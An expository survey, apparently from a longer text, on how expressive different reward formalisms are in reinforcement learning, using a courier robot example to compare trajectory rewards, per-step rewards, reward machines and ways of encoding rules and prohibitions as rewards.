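| Equally expressive | average of a function of one return; average of a function of several returns |
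| More expressive | function of several average returns; function of transition frequencies; function of the trajectory lottery; function of the policy; a direct ranking of any of these four inputs |
| Each can express something the other can't | function of one average return; per-step rewards plus a term for how random the policy is |

A reward machine is a finite automaton that keeps track of relevant facts about the past and issues rewards based on them. Linear temporal logic uses formulas such as "the robot eventually asks", which are either true or false of a trajectory, so each trajectory scores 1 or 0. In a deterministic world, a predictable policy produces only one trajectory, so a formula can't give three such policies three different scores. But a formula can express the requirement that an agent never does something during an endless episode. A policy that never does it scores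 1, while a policy with even a tiny fixed chance of doing it at every step will almost certainly do it eventually, and so scores 0. A trajectory reward can produce this sudden drop, unlike the discounted rewards of a reward machine.

The order of averaging and applying a function also matters. If we apply the function to each trajectory's return and then average, we have a trajectory reward. The threshold preference instead averages the returns first, then tests whether the average is at least ½.

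It is less obvious that a function of a single return can match *every* trajectory reward. The proof turns the return into a code for the trajectory. For the courier, we can give 1 for asking, 1 for taking the garden and 0 for anything else, with a discount factor of 0.1:

| Delivery | Return | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|
| ask, garden | 1.1 | 1 |
| ask, road | 1.0 | 0 |
| no ask, garden | 0.1 | 0 |
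| no ask, road | 0 | 1 |

Each delivery has a different return, so a "wrapper" function can map each return to the designer's score. The same method works in any finite environment if the discount factor is small enough that later rewards can't cancel an earlier difference. But this only works if the wrapper can be any function. In the delivery example, it falls from 1 to 0 and rises to 1 again as the return grows, so a higher return doesn't mean a better delivery.

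Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that a large environment would need an extremely small discount factor and unlimited numerical precision. For example, a record of 20 steps with 1,000 possibilities at each step needs a 60-digit code, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits. They think that in many practical situations it is reasonable to treat trajectory rewards as more expressive than functions of a return.

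The more expressive formalisms can use information that no single trajectory contains. A function of the policy can even depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The courier's owner always says yes, but the designer may care whether the robot would turn back if he said no. A robot that would respect a refusal produces the same trajectories as one that would ignore it, so every trajectory reward gives them the same score. To tell them apart with a trajectory reward, the designer has to change the environment so that the owner sometimes refuses.

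This extra expressive power may be hard to use. A direct ranking of all policies can express any preference between them, but only because it already specifies which policies are best, and the researchers suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formalisms efficiently in general. They also question whether going beyond trajectory rewards would gain much. If there are finitely many trajectories and the designer judges policies by the lotteries they produce, every ranking of lotteries that trajectory rewards cannot express violates independence or continuity. Whether this limitation matters depends on whether people ever have good reason to violate these axioms.

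### The fair coin toss

The best-known candidate for a good reason is fairness. The economist Peter Diamond raised it in 1967 against John Harsanyi's view that social welfare is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Segal explains it in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections* with one kidney and two patients. Each patient has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and welfare is the sum. Giving the kidney to either patient makes welfare 1. If a coin toss decides, each patient's expected utility is ½, so welfare is again 1. Yet many people think two patients with equal claims should get equal chances, and that tossing the coin is better than picking one of them.

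This preference violates independence, which implies that if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, every mixture of the two outcomes is equally good. One response is to revise the theory. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* proposes a single thesis about value to resolve both this conflict and Ellsberg's paradox, in which people's typical choices between bets with known and unknown odds violate the axioms of a related theory.

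A different response keeps the axioms and redescribes the outcomes so that the trajectory includes the toss, as with the courier's real coin. The designer can then give a reward of 1 if either patient gets the kidney after a fair toss and 0 if the doctor picks one of them without a toss.

This works only if the trajectory records both the toss and which coin the doctor used. The result of the toss doesn't reveal the odds, because a coin that lands heads 90% of the time can land the same way as a fair one. Without a record of the coin, the reward would go to rigged tosses too.

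We can also redescribe trajectories to include a log of the probability a program gave to each action it sampled. Even the threshold preference then becomes a trajectory reward, which gives 1 if the logged probability of A is at least ½. If we log the entire policy, the reward can be any function of the policy, and its average is the value of that function.

Independence normally restricts rankings because different policies can lead to the same trajectories, so changing a trajectory's reward to adjust one policy's score also affects the scores of others. If every trajectory contains the policy that produced it, no two policies share a trajectory, and independence no longer rules out any ranking that we can write as a numerical function of the policy. Trajectory rewards still can't express strict priorities between continuous quantities, because no single number can represent them.

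Like Shah, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that expected utility theory can fit any behaviour, because utility is supposed to cover everything an agent ultimately cares about. He says that Lara Buchak opposes "global redescriptions", and that Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin oppose redescription of any kind.

A designer can avoid the extremes by deciding what the record contains before she states her preferences, and by including only facts the grader can check. If the record includes the toss and the coin but not the policy's probabilities, she can express the preference for a fair toss but not the threshold preference. The axioms then constrain her preferences again.

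### Policies without memory

Because an average can't exceed the largest number in it, an agent might seem never to gain anything by acting at random. That is true if it can remember what it has done. Suppose there is one state and two actions, X and Y. The agent acts twice and gets a reward of 1 if its two actions differ. A memoryless policy must choose X with the same probability p both times, so its score is the probability of getting XY or YX:

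J = 2p(1 − p)

Always choosing X or always choosing Y scores 0. The best memoryless policy tosses a fair coin at each step and scores 0.5. An agent that remembers its first action can choose the other one next and score 1.

This is consistent with the rule about averages. If the agent tosses a coin once and then repeats the chosen action, it produces XX or YY and scores 0, which is the average of the two deterministic policies' scores. Tossing at each step also produces XY and YX, which neither of those policies can produce. So the score is linear in the probabilities of trajectories but not in the probabilities of actions. An agent with memory could make all its random choices in advance, which amounts to choosing a complete plan at random, and the best of those plans scores at least as well as the random choice does on average. But a memoryless agent can't carry out the plan "X, then Y"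 because it can't tell the two steps apart.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, cites a similar result from 1994. When an agent can't observe the full state, a randomized memoryless policy can do strictly better than every deterministic memoryless policy.

Memory also affects the comparison of formalisms. Subramani and colleagues prove that two stationary policies produce the same lottery over trajectories if they take every transition equally often (with later steps discounted). This isn't always true when policies can use memory. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the plans XY and YX scores 1, and one that tosses a coin to choose between XX and YY scores 0. Both choose X half the time at each step, so any function of these frequencies must give them the same score. The researchers warn that allowing policies with memory could change their results substantially.

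Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent needs memory to avoid risk. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between another 0 and another 1. Suppose the two chance outcomes are equally likely and the agent's score is its average total minus λ times the variance of that total. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of ¼. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. For λ above 2, choosing the opposite scores higher, but a memoryless agent can't do it.

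A trajectory reward can make this policy optimal by giving a total of 1 the highest score, but it can't reproduce the whole ranking. With λ = 3, a certain total of 0 scores 0 and a certain total of 2 scores 2, but an even chance of 0 or 2 scores 1 − 3 = −2. The mixture ranks below both of its parts, which is impossible under a trajectory reward because the mixture's expected reward is the average of theirs. The formula that the axioms exclude here doesn't capture sensible caution. Few designers would want to rank a certain 0 above a lottery that never gives less than 0 and sometimes gives 2.

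### Treating choice differently from chance

Some widely used algorithms reward randomness directly. They add a bonus proportional to the policy's entropy in each state:

H(π) = −(π(a₁) log π(a₁) + π(a₂) log π(a₂) + …)

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and greatest if all actions are equally likely. When two deliveries are equally good, the bonus makes tossing a coin between them better than either one. No trajectory reward can produce that ranking. Subramani and colleagues prove the same for an entropy penalty, which makes the coin toss worse than either delivery.

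Pitis tries to reconcile the bonus with the axioms by limiting where independence applies. He keeps independence for randomness in the environment, where he applies it to lotteries over deterministic plans. When the agent itself chooses, he replaces independence with two other conditions. *Monotonicity* requires that the agent be more likely to choose better actions, and that improving an option never make the whole set of options worse. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the ratio between two actions' probabilities depend only on the difference between their values, and that an action's probability depend only on how much value the agent would lose without that action.

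With at least three actions, and some assumptions about how values carry over from one step to the next, these conditions lead to a single family of policies:

π(a) is proportional to exp(βQ(a))

Q(a) is the value of taking action a, and β controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. The value of having the choice is the average of Q plus an entropy bonus, H(π)/β, which follows from the axioms.

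A small example shows why the agent needs the bonus. If β is 1 and the only action is worth 1, adding an action worth 0 lowers the agent's average from 1 to 0.73, because it chooses the better action 73% of the time. Without a bonus, the extra option makes the agent worse off. The entropy of the choice is 0.58, so with the bonus the choice is worth 1.31. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose, and sees including it as a design decision. The agent still gives up some reward by choosing randomly, since the reward it collects never falls, and can rise, as β grows and its choices become less random.

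This doesn't justify the preference for a fair toss between patients. With β = 1, choosing at random between two outcomes worth 1 each is worth 1.69 to the agent, but an outside lottery between the same outcomes is worth only 1. The patients have equal chances either way, so they have no reason to care whether the agent or a coin does the randomising.

Pitis describes the condition that links an action's probability to the value lost without it as a strong assumption on which much of the proof depends. Independence of irrelevant alternatives also fails when options are near-duplicates. Suppose the courier chooses between the garden and the road, both worth 1, and takes each half the time. If its designer splits the road into a left and a right pavement, the formula gives each of the three actions probability one third, so the courier now takes the road two thirds of the time. The value of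 the choice rises from 1.69 to 2.10, although the courier can't do anything new.

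## Turning a trajectory reward into per-step rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for per-step rewards, so a designer who has written a trajectory reward usually has to convert it before training an agent. The conversion can fail if the state leaves out something that the trajectory reward depends on. Adding the missing information to the state fixes this, but how practical this is depends on how much the agent has to remember.

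### Why the courier defeats per-step rewards

Any per-step reward for the courier consists of four numbers: a for asking, n for not asking, g for taking the garden and d for taking the road. The robot arrives at the same fork whether or not it has asked, so g and d are the same in both cases.

| Delivery | Total reward | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|
| ask, garden | a + g | 1 |
| no ask, road | n + d | 1 |
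| ask, road | a + d | 0 |
| no ask, garden | n + g | 0 |

The scores of the two deliveries the designer wants add up to a + n + g + d, and so do the scores of the two she rejects. If each wanted delivery scored higher than each rejected one, the wanted pair would have the larger sum. The sums are equal, so no choice of the four numbers works. If she makes both wanted deliveries optimal, the other two become optimal as well.

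Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies g and d by the same factor in every row. Rewarding the next state doesn't help either, because asking and not asking lead to the same fork, and both routes lead to the same door.

She could settle for making only one of the two deliveries best. With a reward of 1 for asking and 1 for the garden, "ask, garden" alone scores highest, with 2. But "no ask, road", which she likes just as much, scores 0 and comes last, below crossing the garden without asking. The same happens with any rewards that make "ask, garden" strictly best, because a must then be greater than n and g greater than d, so n + d is the lowest of the four totals.

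A more forgiving designer might object only to crossing without asking. A reward of 1 for asking and 1 for taking the road gives crossing without asking a score of 0 and every other delivery at least 1. But asking and then taking the road scores 2, so an agent trained on this reward learns to ask needlessly on every trip. The designer can't make the three acceptable deliveries score equally, because crossing without asking would then get the same score.

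### Testing whether a per-step reward exists

Abel and colleagues use the same pattern to prove that some tasks have no per-step reward. Their environment has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies take each action in exactly one state. This is the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The courier's task has the same form if we swap the names of its two routes. No per-step reward can express the task because, under such a reward, the best action in one state can't depend on which of several equally good actions the agent takes in another. For the same reason, no per-step reward can express the task "pick any direction and stick to it" for a robot on a grid if the state contains only the robot's position.

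Their theorem covers three ways to define a task:

- A *set of acceptable policies*. The reward must give all of them the same value from the starting state, and every other policy a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- A *partial ordering of policies*. The designer ranks some pairs of policies and leaves the others open, and the policies' values must agree with her ranking.
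- A *partial ordering of trajectories* of a fixed length. Here the returns must agree with her ranking. She might most want the agent to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, and accept a nearer subgoal within twenty as second best.

For each definition, there is an environment and a task that no per-step reward can express. The theorem assumes finite environments and deterministic policies. It doesn't imply that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of policies. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho later restated the theorem too strongly, in an informal version that covers every finite environment.

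Abel and colleagues also describe another reason a reward can fail to express a task. Suppose only one policy is acceptable, and another differs from it only in what it does in a state that neither ever reaches. The two policies produce the same trajectories, so neither a per-step reward nor a trajectory reward can distinguish them, and adding memory doesn't help as it does in the XOR problem.

For a given task and environment, the designer can find out whether a per-step reward exists. The value of a policy π is

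V(π) = the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states s and actions a

where ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The designer can compute ρ from the environment, which leaves only the rewards unknown. Each requirement that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, looks for rewards that satisfy every inequality with the largest possible margin ε. If ε is positive, the rewards it finds are correct. If the largest possible margin is zero, no per-step reward expresses the task.

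For the courier, "ask, garden" must beat "ask, road" by at least ε, so g ≥ d + ε. "No ask, road" must beat "no ask, garden" by the same margin, so d ≥ g + ε. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so there is no solution.

When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Any unacceptable policy can reach an optimal one through a series of improvements that each change its action in one state. If the acceptable policies beat the fringe, the optimal policy is acceptable, so the series must pass through the fringe. The starting policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, and the acceptable policies beat it too.

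The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. But the input can be huge if the designer wants to rank every policy. With three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies for four states and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The method also needs rewards that can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if each reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm.

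To see how often per-step rewards fail, they ran the linear program on random tasks in small environments, where each task was a set of acceptable policies. The default environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew 200 tasks for each setting and varied six features one at a time, including the number of states and how much the acceptable policies differed from each other. In nearly every setting, no per-step reward could express some of the tasks. Many tasks failed the strict test but passed the looser one, which only requires acceptable policies to be better than the rest.

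The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, as we would expect from the courier example. If two optimal policies make different choices in two states that both policies visit, an agent can follow one policy in the first state and the other in the second and do just as well, whether or not the designer accepts that combination. The researchers warn that these trends may depend on the environments they used. The experiment shows that failures aren't limited to contrived examples, but since designers don't pick their tasks at random, it doesn't show how often they should expect one.

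They also trained an agent with a reward produced by the linear program, on the textbook grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. They accepted only two policies, both very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent steers in a safe direction and relies on slips to make progress. The agent learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, over 50 runs of 250 short episodes. With the designed reward, it quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly further from them, because that reward makes different policies optimal. The comparison shows that the construction works, but not that it saves the designer effort, since she already had to know which policies were acceptable. The researchers attribute the fast learning to how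 much of this knowledge is built into the reward.

A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues give an example with two rooms and two actions, where the agent starts in either room with equal probability. It should take action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch rooms", so the agent ends up in the first room, and the designer can reward it for being there. In the other environment, the actions have the opposite effects, so the same behaviour leads to the second room, and the designer has to reward the agent for being there instead. No single reward for being in a room works in both environments.

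Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. In this example, a reward of 1 for the correct action in each room would work in both environments. The researchers suspect but don't prove that other tasks would cause the same problem for rewards that depend on actions. If the designer knows which environments the agent might face, she can put the inequalities for all of them into one linear program, which will find a common reward if one exists.

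### The fifth axiom

The linear program tests one task at a time. The five axioms of Bowling and colleagues give a general condition: a per-step reward exists exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy all of them. The one that goes beyond the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is called *temporal γ-indifference*. Let A and B be two lotteries over histories, and let t·A be the lottery A with an extra step t in front. The axiom is a condition on preferences, but it is easier to read in terms of the designer's utility u:

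u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The extra step may shrink the difference between A and B by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but can't otherwise change it. For example, if γ(t) is 1 and the agent has an equal chance of A and B, the designer doesn't care which of them begins with a tedious errand.

If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

where r(t) is the utility of the step t by itself. This is the usual recursive formula for a return, with r as the per-step reward and γ(t) as the discount.

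The discount can differ from step to step, which gives the designer some freedom that a fixed γ doesn't. Suppose she thinks nothing else about a trip matters once the robot has crushed the parcel. She can give the step where this happens a reward of −1 and a discount of 0, so that later rewards don't count. With a fixed positive γ, the robot could make up for the damage by collecting rewards afterwards.

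But variable discounts don't help with the courier. Let D be the utility of taking the garden minus the utility of taking the road. After asking, the garden is better by 1, so γ(ask) × D = 1. After not asking, it is worse by 1, so γ(no ask) × D = −1. Since discounts can't be negative, D would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

Bowling and colleagues also show that if discounts may be greater than 1, the fifth axiom can be replaced by a simpler one from earlier work by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. It requires that adding the same step before both A and B leaves their ranking unchanged. A per-step reward can therefore express many preferences about the past, but not one in which the past reverses the ranking of what comes next, as promises, permissions and apologies often do.

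### Which tasks a trajectory reward recovers

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three kinds of task that per-step rewards mostly can't express. To count as expressing a task, a reward must rank all policies correctly, not just make the best one optimal. They don't discuss trajectory rewards, which can express some of these tasks but not others.

In *multi-objective* tasks, the agent has several rewards and a rule for combining their averages. Skalse and Abate prove that one per-step reward can replace them only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes giving one reward strict priority over another, maximising the lowest average, counting how many averages reach a threshold, and maximising one average while keeping another above a limit.

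A trajectory reward doesn't help when the rule applies to averages. Suppose one action helps only Ann and another helps only Bob. A designer who wants to maximise the lower of their averages prefers choosing between the actions by coin toss to always taking either one, and no trajectory reward can produce that ranking.

A trajectory reward can express the designer's preference if she cares about the lower of Ann's and Bob's totals within each trajectory. Suppose each trajectory is one day, and the agent helps one of them in the morning and one in the afternoon. Helping each of them once scores 1, and helping the same person twice scores 0. A per-step reward can't express this unless the afternoon state shows who got help in the morning.

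*Risk-sensitive* tasks are easier to recover. A cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function, which flattens out as its input grows, to each return before averaging. If the function is the square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

Skalse and Abate prove that per-step rewards can't reproduce objectives that apply a square root or logarithm to the return. If two per-step rewards rank all trajectories the same way and the discount factor is at least ½, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Square roots and logarithms don't have this form. A trajectory reward can express these objectives because it can apply any function f to the return, R(τ) = f(G(τ)). It can't express a penalty on the variance of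 the return, because variance depends on the whole probability distribution over trajectories.

Their theorem considers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment doesn't allow. They note that in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a per-step reward can apply any function to the return. They regard this as a poor solution because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment. But it suggests a fix, which is to add the whole history to the state, because this turns any environment into a tree.

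*Modal* tasks depend on what the agent could have done. One example is "Always be able to return to the start", which requires the agent to keep the option open but not to use it. In any one known environment, a per-step reward can express such a task, since the designer can list the states from which return is possible. Skalse and Abate prove that no single per-step reward works in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

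Trajectory rewards have the same limitation. A robot that walks through a gate and never looks back produces the same trajectory whether the gate locks behind it or stays open, so a trajectory reward must score both cases the same.

| Task | Per-step reward | Trajectory reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of average returns | yes | yes |
| Other rules for average returns, such as maximising the lowest | rarely | rarely |
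| Lowest of several returns within each trajectory | rarely | yes |
| Concave function of the return | no, if γ is at least ½ | yes |
| Keeping an option open in one known environment | yes | yes |
| Keeping an option open in any environment | no | no |

### Paying for changes in a running score

For a task that a trajectory reward can express, the designer can always spread the reward over the steps. She first chooses a score Φ(h) for every unfinished history h. The empty history gets 0, and a complete trajectory gets its trajectory reward. At each step, the agent receives the change in this score:

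r_t = Φ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1})

where h_t is the history after t steps. When we add up the rewards, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = Φ(h_T) − Φ(h₀) = R(τ)

A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum. Bowling and colleagues use one to construct their history-dependent reward from the four classic axioms.

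In the courier's case, the designer might set Φ to ½ after the first step, whatever the robot did. The robot then receives ½ at step one, and at step two another ½ if the route is right or −½ if it is wrong. The totals are 1 and 0, as she wanted. If she sets Φ to 0 after the first step instead, the robot receives its whole reward at the end. Her choice affects how early the robot gets feedback but not its total reward.

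The cancellation depends on subtracting reward whenever the score falls. Abel and Ho describe a marathon runner in training who rewards herself for running faster than the day before. Suppose her time improves by ten minutes, gets worse by ten, and then improves by ten again. If she counts only the improvements, she collects 20 points for a net gain of ten minutes, and she could collect more by repeating the cycle. If she also subtracts 10 points for the bad day, her total is 10, which matches her net gain.

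Discounting breaks the cancellation because it shrinks later payments more than earlier ones. For a trajectory of two steps, the discounted total is

Φ(h₁) + γ[R(τ) − Φ(h₁)] = γR(τ) + (1 − γ)Φ(h₁)

so part of the intermediate score remains. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer gives an intermediate score of 1 for asking and 0 for not asking. "Ask, garden" then totals 1 and "no ask, road" only 0.9, so the robot learns to ask on every trip.

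To correct this, she can divide each payment by the discount that the algorithm will apply to it:

r_t = [Φ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1})] / γ^(t−1)

The discounts now cancel, and the total is again R(τ), but the per-step rewards grow over time. With γ = 0.9, she has to multiply the reward at step 100 by about 34,000, which would make training unstable for most algorithms.

If all episodes have the same length T, she can instead give a reward of γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1}) at each step. The discounted sum is then γ^T × R(τ), which ranks policies the same way R does. If the lengths vary, this method shrinks the scores of longer trajectories more. For episodes that are sure to end, the simplest solution is to train without discounting.

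Telescoping produces a reward at every step, but each reward may still depend on everything that came before. In the courier example, taking the garden route gives a reward of ½ if the robot asked and −½ if it didn't, although the robot is at the same fork in both cases. If an algorithm keeps only one estimate for each route and the robot has asked on half of its trips, both estimates average to zero. The algorithm may still drift into one of the two acceptable habits, but it can't learn to choose the route based on whether the robot asked.

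### Adding one bit to the courier's state

The courier only needs to remember whether it has permission. If the designer adds this to the state, the single fork becomes two, one with permission and one without. She can now reward the garden when the courier has permission and the road when it doesn't. The impossibility proof no longer applies, because it assumed that the garden earns the same g whether or not the courier has asked. Bowling and colleagues cite 2022 follow-up work in which Abel and others resolved the XOR example by constructing a richer state in a similar way.

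A *reward machine* is a systematic way to add such memory. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, define it by a finite set of nodes, a starting node, a list of possible events, a rule that gives the next node for each node and event, and a rule that gives the reward. A separate labelling function translates what happens in the environment into events. The courier starts in the node "no permission":

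| Node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no permission | asks | has permission | 0 |
| no permission | doesn't ask | no permission | 0 |
| no permission | takes the garden | finished | 0 |
| no permission | takes the road | finished | 1 |
| has permission | takes the garden | finished | 1 |
| has permission | takes the road | finished | 0 |

To train the courier robot, the designer combines the environment and the machine. Each state of the combined system is a pair, such as (fork, has permission), and the reward depends only on the current pair and what the robot does next. Any algorithm for per-step rewards will then work, as long as the robot can see both the environment and the machine's current node. If only the grader keeps track of permission, the rewards are correct but the robot lacks the information it needs to choose its route.

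This machine reads the robot's actions. In Shehab and colleagues' definition, the labelling function reads only the environment's state, and asking doesn't change the courier's state. A machine defined that way would not register the request unless the designer made it change the state, for example by having the owner open the gate.

For risk-sensitive tasks, the agent needs to remember its running total of reward. Suppose an agent maximises the average square root of its final total and has to choose between 5 for certain and an even chance of 11 or nothing. It should take the 5 if its total so far is 0, but gamble if its total is 100, because the average square root is then 10.27 with the gamble and 10.25 with the certain 5. Once the state includes the running total, the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in the total's square root. Starting from 0, these rewards add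 up to the square root of the final total.

This is the idea behind *stock-augmented* methods, where the stock is a running total that the agent keeps as part of its state. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and others, who combine a stock with algorithms that learn the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average. Their approach can handle goals such as keeping a total within a given range. For example, a robot with a daily noise allowance must track how much of it is left.

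### Learning what to remember

In these examples, it was obvious what to add. Shehab and colleagues consider cases where nobody has written the machine or the labels and the learner sees no rewards. The learner gets a model of the environment and the behaviour of an expert whose actions may depend on the past. If the expert behaves differently in the same state after two different pasts, those pasts must have led to different nodes. For example, if a robot picks up a parcel at the depot on some visits and drives straight past on others, an observer can infer that it is keeping track of something.

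Each such pair of pasts becomes a logical constraint. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of constraints, looks for transitions and labels that fit all of them. Shehab and colleagues prove that if the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u nodes, pasts of up to |S| × u² steps contain all the constraints that matter. With ten states and three nodes, that is 90 steps. A second version of the method needs less data because it asks the expert to continue particular trajectories. Once the machine is found, an existing method can work out rewards that fit it.

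They test their method on small grid worlds and assume that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities, which it would normally have to estimate from examples. The method also recovers only one machine that explains the expert's behaviour, and there may be others. Since the recorded pasts contain only states, the courier's past would look the same before both routes, and the learner couldn't discover why the courier sometimes takes the garden route.

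Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, starts from preferences instead of behaviour and looks for the smallest memory that is sufficient. He treats two histories as equivalent if they end in the same physical state, every plan for the future is equally good after both, and they remain equivalent after any identical next step. The memory then only has to record which group of equivalent histories the agent's history belongs to.

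For the courier, "asked" and "didn't ask" belong in different groups, because taking the garden is worth 1 if the robot asked and 0 if it didn't. Histories that differ only in whether the robot rang the bell or knocked belong in the same group, because the designer doesn't care which it did. This grouping gives the single bit that we added by hand.

Haskell proves that no smaller memory added to the physical state allows the same step-by-step evaluation. The result covers more than trajectory rewards, since his decision-maker doesn't have to evaluate risks by averaging. His framework can describe, for example, someone whose enjoyment of a meal depends on what they are used to eating. But the result applies only to problems with a fixed number of steps and assumes preferences are consistent over time. Planning with the smallest memory also requires that the agent's available choices depend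 only on that memory and the physical state. If the courier can cross the garden only with enough battery left, its state must include the battery charge, even if the designer doesn't care about it.

### The cost of memory

Memory multiplies the number of states. If the environment has |S| states and the reward machine has |U| nodes, the agent may have to learn what to do in |S| × |U| combinations. One bit of memory doubles the number, so a courier with 50 possible locations needs 100 states to remember a single permission. If it collects separate permissions for 20 gardens before setting out, it needs 20 bits and more than 52 million states. One bit is enough if the courier instead asks at each gate and crosses straight away, because it can forget the permission once it has crossed.

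The designer can therefore reduce the memory needed by changing what she asks for. A rule about the last request needs very little memory, while a rule about how many times the robot has disturbed each owner needs a counter for every owner. If a running total can take infinitely many values, an algorithm that stores its estimates in a table has to round it.

Including the whole history in the state always works when episodes are finite. The designer can give a reward of 0 until the end and then R(τ), which is a per-step reward because the last state contains all of τ. A language model's state already contains the text so far. But with full histories as states, the agent never returns to the same state within an episode, and in a large environment it will rarely see one twice during training. An algorithm that learns each state separately then has almost no data on each one. To learn more,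 it has to treat some histories as similar, and if it groups histories in which the courier asked with histories in which it didn't, the original problem comes back.

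## Writing rules, promises and virtues as trajectory rewards

With enough memory, an agent can in principle learn from any trajectory reward its designer writes down. But people hold their values as beliefs like "trespassing is wrong", "I should keep my promises" or "honesty is a virtue", not as scores for trajectories. To train an agent on such a value, the designer has to decide what the trajectory must record and what number each record should get. The table gives a simple translation of five values.

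| Value | What the trajectory must record | Reward | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trespass | where the courier went and whether it had permission | a large penalty for each trespass | the "never" |
| Keep your promises | each promise, its deadline and what happened | a penalty for each broken promise | the difference between a duty and a fee |
| Don't break promises yourself, even to stop others breaking theirs | also who broke each promise | a penalty for the agent's own breaches only | responsibility for what others do on its behalf |
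| Be considerate | considerate acts, such as asking first | points for each act | the motive |
| Freedom and security, which have no common scale | how much of each the person gets | no single number fits | the refusal to compare |

### A prohibition and its price

Suppose a delivery is worth 1 and a trespass costs 100. The courier can leave the parcel at the depot and score 0, or deliver it by a path beside a garden, where it slips onto the flower bed with probability p. Taking the path scores on average

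1 − 100p

so the courier takes it whenever p is below 1%. At a risk of 0.9%, a thousand trips earn 1,000 points for deliveries and lose about 900 for nine trespasses, which is still 100 points better than staying at the depot. The designer wanted to forbid trespassing, but she has only put a price on it.

A higher penalty lowers the acceptable risk, but not to zero. With a penalty of a million, the courier accepts any risk below one in a million. The limit on acceptable risk also depends on the alternatives. If a risk-free road gets the parcel there slightly late, for 0.99 points, the path gains the courier only 0.01 points. With the original penalty of 100, the courier then accepts only risks below 0.01%, a hundredth of the limit without that road.

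An infinite penalty doesn't help, because every policy with any risk of trespass would average minus infinity. A courier that trespasses once in a million trips would rank the same as one that trespasses every day.

Choices are easier to ban than results. The courier can't rule out slipping, but it controls whether it turns in at the gate. Suppose only this choice counts as trespassing and the courier can earn at most 30 points in an episode. A penalty of 31 is then enough, because a courier about to turn in would always do better to stop at the gate and earn nothing more. Many moral rules likewise forbid acts rather than accidents. But the grader must be able to tell turning from slipping, and the problem of risk returns if the courier isn't sure whether the land is private.

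Two stricter ways of writing the ban give up the single number. A hard constraint removes forbidden options before the agent chooses. A strict priority compares options by their risk of trespass first and uses deliveries only to break ties. Suppose the courier has these options:

| Option | Chance of trespass | Value of the delivery | Score with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay at the depot | 0% | 0 | 0 |
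| road | 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| garden path | 0.4% | 1 | 0.6 |

With the penalty, the path is best. A strict priority and a constraint that allows no risk both keep the courier at the depot. If the courier is already out and can take only the road or the path, the strict priority selects the road, but the constraint rules out both.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, describe a system that addresses this problem. A "normative supervisor" checks the agent's possible actions against a set of norms and passes on only the legal ones. If no action is legal, it falls back on a more relaxed set. Without such a fallback, a robot may freeze. Tennant and colleagues cite an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot puts its human colleagues in great danger by standing still, because moving either way might break one of its laws. They also cite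 an experiment in which "ethical" robots became deadlocked similarly. Hard rules have other problems. Nobody has a definition of harm that covers every situation a robot might meet, people have preferences they can't put into words, and they disagree about which rule should win when two conflict.

An agent with a strict priority can always choose when it has finitely many options, because some option always ranks first. But it would give up any amount of the lower-priority value for the smallest gain in the higher-priority one. The courier would take a two-day detour to reduce the risk of trespass from 0.1% to 0.0999%. Exact ties in that risk are rare, so deliveries would hardly ever affect its choice.

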